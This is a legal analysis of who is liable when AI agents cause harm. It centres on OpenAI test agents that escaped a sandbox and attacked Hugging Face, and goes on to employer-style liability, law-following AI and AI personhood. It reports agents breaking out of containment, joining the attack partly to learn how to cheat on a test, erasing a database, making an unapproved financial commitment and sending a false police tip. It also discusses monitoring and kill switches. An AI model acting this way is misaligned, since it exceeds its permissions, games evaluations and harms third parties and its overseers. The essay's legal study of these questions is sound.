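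A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports that argument. The court held that an association of doctors could rely on staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, as long as it had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI may reply that giving briefings about AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

LASST wants an injunction instead of damages. The proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorization, directly or through AI agents. If a court adopted that wording, another accidental escape might not violate the order. An order to monitor every test, or to keep such tests on computers with no route to the internet, would do more to prevent another escape. Pusateri called the breach a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

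Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a case that four advocacy groups brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies keep developing their systems despite knowing they have no reliable way to control them. The lack of intent is part of the accusation, since the alleged danger is that the systems do things their makers did not choose. The case also asks far more of a judge than *LASST v. OpenAI* does, because it challenges the companies' whole approach to development.

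### What Hugging Face itself could claim

Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which does not require intent. Its best evidence that OpenAI was careless would be the warnings in May, June and early July. Hugging Face could also quote OpenAI's statement in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. A test of what a model can do is less informative if safeguards block the model, and the agents used flaws that nobody had previously discovered. But a company can let a model attack practice targets freely while another system watches for attempts to leave the sandbox. The agents' recorded reasoning cannot count as criminal intent, but a monitor can check it for plans that an agent describes as unauthorized.

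The type of loss could be a larger obstacle, because California courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, such as lost sales. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that the agents damaged its property, perhaps by altering its systems or data.

Hugging Face could instead argue that the test was abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and therefore subject to strict liability. It would be in a better position than the mink farmer in *Foster*, because a break-in is the harm people would expect from agents built to exploit software. But a court would first have to add AI testing to a short list of activities that mostly involve physical dangers, and courts rarely extend that list.

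None of the theories in the table depends on whether an AI agent has a mind, but the first two require proof of what people at OpenAI intended or knew.

| Theory | Who can use it | State of mind to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking offense | Prosecutors | Intent to gain unauthorized access | No employee appears to have intended it |
| State computer-access law | Hugging Face directly; LASST through the Unfair Competition Law | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | What OpenAI knew at the time; for LASST, its own loss |
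| Public nuisance | California | Possibly knowledge of the hazard | A continuing danger to the public |
| Deceptive business practice | California | None | Promises that were likely to mislead |
| Negligence | Hugging Face | None | Lack of reasonable care, and more than financial loss |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Hugging Face | None | Whether AI testing belongs in the category |

California's deception claim is the easiest to win, because Bonta can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. But it would hold OpenAI liable for misleading the public about the risk, not for the break-in. A company that lost control of its agents in the same way but had made no promises might not be liable under such a claim.

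### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation covers safety incidents and safeguards.

Like Bonta, the FTC can act against deceptive promises without proving intent. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. People who stored data on Hugging Face could hardly have protected themselves from OpenAI's test, but the FTC would still need evidence that they suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury.

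The FTC would not need Ferguson's theory that AI agents only do what someone tells them to do, and the Hugging Face attack is a poor example of it. Investigating OpenAI's safeguards would also lead to a more useful order than searching for whoever gave the instruction. The agency normally obtains such an order for a first violation and can seek fines if the company later disobeys it.

### Proposals in Congress

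At the Senate hearing, Ohm said that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could already apply to some of these incidents, but he expected years of confusing case law. Liu reports that Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. The July attack might not qualify, since it injured nobody and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure.

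The subcommittee's chair, Republican Josh Hawley, prefers a test based on recklessness. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley introduced the bill with Democrat Chris Murphy.

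Hawley's approach would remove the need to prove that someone intended the break-in. If courts gave recklessness its usual meaning in criminal law, which is consciously ignoring a risk, a case like this one would depend on who approved the return to testing on July 7 and what they had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not understand the message board would then be an important defense. This rule could discourage managers from asking questions, because a person cannot consciously ignore a risk they have never heard of. Strict liability would avoid that incentive, but it would also make a laboratory liable even if it had been careful.

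Several other bills concern precautions:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).
- A bill by six House members would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidance on securing AI agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
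- A bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy.

Published standards could support lawsuits as well as prevent accidents. A plaintiff can more easily prove carelessness if a company ignored a published standard, much as the city's repair order helped the injured couple in *Mallor*. But standards alone would not compensate anyone, and a kill switch helps only if the company notices the problem. OpenAI stopped its test on July 19 or 20, about a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

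Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court. The parties remained divided in December. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats planned investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws.

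A new liability rule would also not ensure that a company could pay for a much larger accident. The advocacy groups suing the five companies quote a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. For harm on that scale, a victim could win under any of these theories and still collect only part of the loss.

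## Should AI agents be treated like employees, or as legal persons?

If human employees had attacked Hugging Face as part of their work, OpenAI might have owed compensation even if it had supervised them carefully. Because AI agents carried out the attack, Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Some scholars would remove this difference by treating an AI agent like an employee. Others would impose legal duties on the agent itself, and a few would make it a legal person that pays damages from its own funds.

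### What an employer pays for

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, including doing the assigned work badly or in a forbidden way. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the employer is liable even if it told the driver never to speed.

The employer's liability ends when the employee abandons the job for private purposes. An English judge in 1834 called this going on "a frolic of his own". A small departure, called a detour, does not end liability. The employer is still liable for a driver who goes two streets out of the way for lunch, but not for one who takes the van to another city to visit a friend.

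The Restatement of Agency draws this line by the employee's purpose, excluding an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer. Some courts look instead at the risks the employer's activity creates. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the drydock that held it, and part of the dock sank. He was not acting to serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because it could foresee that sailors coming and going might do some damage.

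A business is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a plumber with a separate business who agrees to fix a leak and decides how to do it. The rule has exceptions, including the nondelegable duty that made building owners liable when elevator contractors were careless.

### Software in the employee's place

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes applying the employer's rule to AI. She compares agency with other analogies scholars have suggested, including products, animals, electronic persons and slaves, and concludes that agency fits best. Lior expects the rule to compensate victims while allowing the industry to keep developing.

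The best argument for the rule is Schneier's point that companies should not escape liability by replacing employees with software. If the law treats software as a tool, a company that replaces ten clerks with a program may save not only their salaries but also the money it would have had to pay for their careless mistakes, even if the program makes the same ones.

The frolic exception should rarely help a deployer, since software has no personal business to pursue. The coding agent that erased PocketOS's database was trying to get past a login problem in its assigned work, which is closer to a driver's reckless shortcut than to a private trip. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they mostly joined the attack to learn how to cheat on OpenAI's test, and the company could argue that this did not serve its purposes. The reasoning in *Bushey* would defeat that argument, because running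 thousands of agents built to break into computers creates a risk that they will break into the wrong ones. A legislature that adopts employer-style liability for AI should choose this risk-based test because it does not require courts to work out a program's motives.

The contractor rule could be a more serious problem for the proposal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

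Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires a contractor, because he set the goal and the program chose the means. On this view he should not automatically answer for the sponsorship. Responsibility may instead fall on the developer or deployer that let the program make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts check the program's log for four things:

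- whether a person had set an overall objective;
- whether a chain of subgoals or actions connected that objective to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the program's permissions;
- whether it was a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, that the program took without asking.

If no chain connects the objective to the harm, Yao calls the episode a "computational frolic". The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the program drift. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that begins encouraging self-harm without prompting from the user.

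This approach is fair to Heyneman, a private user who was misled by a product's design. It works badly when the user is a business, because a company could reduce its liability by giving vaguer instructions. The contractor rule also assumes that the contractor has a separate business that can buy insurance and defend a lawsuit. An AI agent has no such business, so the injured person would lose one defendant and might have to prove a design defect against another. To reduce these problems, Yao proposes that users who knowingly grant broad powers share the blame, and that courts draw conclusions against companies that have kept poor logs.

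A sensible employer-style rule would cover businesses but not most private users. It would also disallow the contractor defense when the only contractor is software.

Deployers can object that they have less control over an AI agent than over an employee. A restaurant that subscribes to a booking program cannot retrain it or inspect the model. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt doubts that the usual methods of managing human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. These limits weaken the argument that employer-style liability would make AI agents safer, but not the argument for compensating customers. The restaurant, not the customer, still chooses which tasks to hand over and which accounts to connect. It may be able to recover what it pays from its supplier, although suppliers' contracts often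 prevent this.

### How can a program commit a wrong?

An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, which normally means breaching a duty. A program is not a legal person, so it has no duties to breach. The court in *Mobley* avoided this difficulty because the agent there was Workday, a company.

A legislature could settle a program's legal status by making deployers liable as if the program were an employee. Courts would then need a way to judge the program's behavior without examining its state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Contract and negligence law already apply such standards to people. Without them, a company could avoid rules that depend on intent by giving the work to a program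 that has no intentions.

Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use AI programs, not on the programs themselves. They argue that choosing software over a human worker should not reduce the care these people and companies owe. The word "agents" in their title describes a source of risk and does not give the programs legal status.

A court still has to decide whether to compare the program with a human or with other programs. Suppose a pharmacy's staff used to make a serious error in one prescription in 1,000, and its new program makes one in 10,000. But the program's errors are strange, and it gives a child a dose meant for a horse, which no competent pharmacist would do. If the court compares the program with a human, the pharmacy pays damages. If the court compares it with other programs and they all make the same rare error, the child's family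 could lose.

In 2019, an expert group that advised the European Commission proposed that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable as it would be for the helpers. Courts would measure the technology against human performance until it outperformed people, and then against comparable technology. The group meant this switch to raise the standard as machines improved, but the pharmacy example shows that it could also excuse errors that only machines make. A court could prevent this by requiring the program to meet both standards.

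Mukherjee and Chang suggest a different kind of evidence, which they call operational agency. They would examine three features of an AI system as substitutes for the mental states and care that the law looks for in people:

| What the law looks for in a person | What a court would examine in the AI system |
|---|---|
| Intent | How it pursues goals |
| Foresight | How it predicts the results of its actions |
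| Reasonable care | Its safety features |

The court would then draw a graph connecting the system's behavior to the choices of its developers, deployers and users, and divide responsibility among them. In one example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and the program creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The graph would help the court see whether the user asked for the copying, the developer made it likely, or the deployer removed a safeguard.

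The safety features are the most useful of the three as evidence of intent, because people chose them and a court can ask why. Goal pursuit is weaker evidence of anyone's intent, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Mukherjee and Chang intend their method to uncover human fault, but a judge who used it carelessly could convict a person because of how a machine behaved.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a list of factors. It separates this question from whether the system has any legal status. For example, a court could treat a chatbot's false statement as deliberate in a lawsuit against the company without deciding that the chatbot has a mind or can own property.

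### Duties without rights

Another approach would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and could also commit fraud or break into computers as well as human criminals. The paper proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. Ning and Ding explain that these duties would not depend on personhood.

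An order to commit a crime does not excuse a human employee who follows it, but a program built only to obey would carry it out. Harm can also result from an innocent request. Riedl and Desai repeat an imaginary example in which a student asks how to avoid a boring lecture and the AI agent phones in a bomb threat. An agent that followed the law would not make the call, while employer-style liability would determine who pays for the harm afterward.

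Such a design might have helped in the Hugging Face attack, because a law-following agent would have stopped or asked a person as soon as it suspected that the attack was unauthorized. Duties of this kind would also make the employer's rule easier to apply, because a court could identify the program's wrong by asking which duty it had breached.

But a duty normally comes with a penalty, and a program cannot pay one. The penalty has to fall on a developer that sells an agent without the required safeguards, or on a deployer that removes them, so the "duty of the AI" is largely a design standard for companies. The standard is still useful because inspectors can test, before anyone gets hurt, whether an agent refuses illegal orders. Riedl and Desai expect ordinary safety training to produce many such refusals, but they note that a malicious user can run a model without that training.

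The law is also often unclear. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and investor presentations to AI agents. One agent collects data from websites whose terms may forbid it, another takes ideas from patent databases, and a third writes optimistic forecasts that might amount to fraud. Lawyers could disagree about each case. An agent that refused whenever there was doubt would be nearly useless, but one that always gave itself the benefit of the doubt would not meaningfully be following the law. The duty to obey the law is therefore easier to defend for clear crimes, such as phoning in a bomb threat, than for the law as a whole.

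### The case for an electronic person

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged the property. Solum answered that it could be insured. He separately considered whether an AI might one day deserve constitutional rights. A legislature can create a legal person for convenience, as it does with companies, or because it believes a being deserves moral recognition.

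In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) finds neither reason sufficient at present to make AI a legal person. He argues that most legal systems could do so, but that none has to and none should. He dismisses some early gestures as publicity stunts, including Saudi Arabia's 2017 decision to grant citizenship to a robot named Sophia.

The European Parliament made the best-known official proposal in February 2017. It voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing that it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. The Commission never proposed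 such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The objection about "responsibility laundering" comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that victims could be left with a claim against an entity with no assets. Chesterman applies the warning to an automated vehicle. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.

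Even legal persons with far more money than a car have been unable to pay their debts. The International Tin Council, an organization of governments that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member governments did not have to pay its debts, because the Council was a separate legal person.

### Fifty thousand dollars and a $5 million accident

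Suppose a company sets up an AI entity to run public swimming pools. The entity is a legal person that holds $50,000 and sends its profits to the company. It adds the wrong amount of chlorine and injures 100 swimmers, causing each $50,000 of harm, or $5 million in total.

| Who is liable | Money available | What each swimmer collects |
|---|---|---|
| The AI entity, uninsured | $50,000 | $500 |
| The AI entity, with $1 million of compulsory insurance | $1.05 million | $10,500 |
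| The AI entity, with $5 million of compulsory insurance | $5.05 million | $50,000 |
| The company, as employer, with $8 million in assets | $8 million | $50,000 |
| The company, as employer, with $200,000 in assets and no insurance | $200,000 | $2,000 |

The swimmers can recover all their losses only if someone liable has enough money or insurance. Treating the AI entity as a legal person provides neither. Employer-style liability works better if the company is rich, but it also fails if the company has almost no assets.

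The amount of insurance also affects safety. Suppose such an accident has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. A sensor that costs $3,000 a year and halves the risk would be worth buying, because it would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year.

The uninsured AI entity would not buy the sensor. It can lose no more than $50,000, so its expected loss is $100 a year, and the sensor would save it $50 of that. With $1 million of insurance, the sensor would save about $1,050 a year in premiums and expected losses, which is still too little to justify buying it. With $5 million of insurance, the sensor would cut the yearly premium from about $10,000 to $5,000, which would make it worth buying. These figures assume that premiums exclude the insurer's own costs and that the insurer gives a discount for the sensor. If the insurer charged everyone the same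 premium, the entity would lose this incentive to buy it.

A defendant with too little money to pay a judgment has too little reason to prevent the harm, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can solve it, but a legislature could require a company to buy the same policy without making its software a legal person. Britain already does something similar with automated vehicles. Making the software a person would also protect the company from any claim above the insured amount.

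### Companies run by AI

Defenders of personhood reply that ordinary companies offer their owners the same protection. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name.

They start from the problem that it can be hard to tell which AI system did something. They imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and consults programs from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved connecting to the contractor's network.

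Under the proposal, every legally valid action by an A-corp would carry a digital certificate that leads back to a public register of owners. The AI system in charge could issue narrower permissions to other programs, such as one that authorizes purchases up to $100. The bank or seller would check the permission before accepting the order. A similar check would have stopped the $900 plane ticket. An A-corp could not use the frolic defense, because the law would treat any action under its certificate as the A-corp's own.

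Arbel and colleagues also want to influence the AI systems directly. They argue that holding only the owners liable would be like holding Walmart liable for a murder committed by an employee, but never the employee. Owners cannot watch everything their AI agents do. An AI system that needs money and computing power to pursue its goals would have a reason to avoid fines, whether or not it is conscious.

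That incentive is limited in the pool example, because an A-corp with $50,000 has as little reason to buy the sensor as the AI entity did. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for the owners, at least at first, and rely on existing rules to deal with abuses. A court can hold owners liable for their own carelessness, recover money they moved out of creditors' reach, or make them pay the company's debts ("piercing the corporate veil"). They admit that an owner might take an A-corp's money as dividends and then close the company.

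Piercing the veil is an unreliable remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two taxis, each with the minimum $10,000 of insurance, and one of its shareholders also owned shares in nine other companies set up the same way. New York's highest court refused to make him pay merely because the company had too little money. The judges said that if the required insurance was inadequate, the legislature should raise it. An owner could divide a fleet of AI agents among hundreds of A-corps in the same way.

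Arbel and colleagues concede that pedestrians, unlike customers, cannot avoid an A-corp with too little money, because they do not choose which AI-operated vehicle hits them. They therefore want the law to eventually require registration of AI agents that act in public. The register is the most valuable part of their proposal, and it does not depend on limited liability, since a state could make deployers register their AI agents while holding the deployers fully liable.

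### Deodands, ships and Roman slaves

Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents point out that the law has often held things other than living people responsible for harm, but the older examples support their case less than they seem to.

For centuries in England, an object that caused a person's death was a deodand, and its owner had to give it, or its value, to the Crown. A coroner's jury set the amount, and nobody had to prove that the owner was careless. Juries often set small sums for carts and horses, but railways made deodands expensive. After a crash at Sonning in 1841 killed at least eight passengers, a jury valued the engine and trucks at £1,000. The victims' families had no right to the money. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and gave families the right to sue whoever had wrongfully caused a death. This replaced a penalty attached to the object with a claim against a responsible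 person, whereas electronic personhood would move liability from a person to the machine.

Ships are a better precedent. Someone with a collision claim can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a ship liable for the mistake of a pilot whom New York law had required it to take. The injured party could recover from the ship even though its owner had not freely chosen the pilot. The situation is similar when an AI agent causes harm but its deployer did nothing wrong.

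Seizing a ship to enforce a claim works because the ship is valuable and has to enter a port sooner or later. Its owner usually appears in court and offers security to get it released. In 1998 the House of Lords concluded that the owners were the real defendants in such a case, and that treating the ship as the defendant was a fiction. Seizing a copy of an AI model would achieve little, since another copy could continue the work and the seized one might have no resale value. A court would do better to seize the bank account or the computers that the AI agent uses.

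The Roman *peculium* let creditors collect from the fund that an enslaved person managed, and the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls it a sort of "proto-limited liability company". But it dealt mainly with business debts. If an enslaved person injured someone or stole, the master could either pay the damages or hand the person over to the victim. Under the same rule, a deployer facing a $5 million claim would choose to hand over a copy of its software instead of paying. Chesterman adds that long-discarded laws on slavery are not the strongest foundation for a modern proposal.

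Companies are the most successful example of nonhuman legal persons, but humans run them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it, so making it a legal person would give it a name and property, as a company has, without the people who make a company accountable. A-corps have human owners, but those owners would not necessarily make the A-corps' decisions or even know about them.

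Personhood may add little even when an AI has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the law may need a default status for an "orphan" AI, one whose owner or guardian has disappeared. Employer-style liability would fail here because there is no employer to sue. But if the orphan has money, a court could seize the money by a procedure like the one for ships. American prosecutors already bring cases against property, as in *United States v. $124,700*. If the orphan has no money, its victims would gain nothing from being able to sue it, and a compensation fund paid for by the industry would help them more.

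### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" and applies the same rule to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, animals, land or bodies of water. These laws responded partly to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes.

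A more detailed Ohio bill, House Bill 469, was introduced in 2025. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It would also make human owners and users responsible for harm the systems cause, a subject the Idaho and Utah provisions do not address.

Bans on AI personhood prevent a company from telling a victim to sue its software, but like California's AB 316, they do not establish that the company must pay instead. They also do not clearly prevent employer-style liability, since a legislature can make a deployer pay for a program's conduct without calling the program a person. Ning and Ding criticize the laws in Idaho and Utah as reactive measures that ignore the options between treating AI as a tool and treating it as a person.

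A founder may also be able to get around a ban on AI personhood. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person and the program would control it. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, but the founder can avoid this by remaining a member and leaving every decision to the software. Wyoming and Tennessee already let organizations register as companies even if software does much of the governing. The ban does not apply to such a company, so its creditors would depend on the same rules about owners and insurance as the pedestrian in *Walkovszky*.
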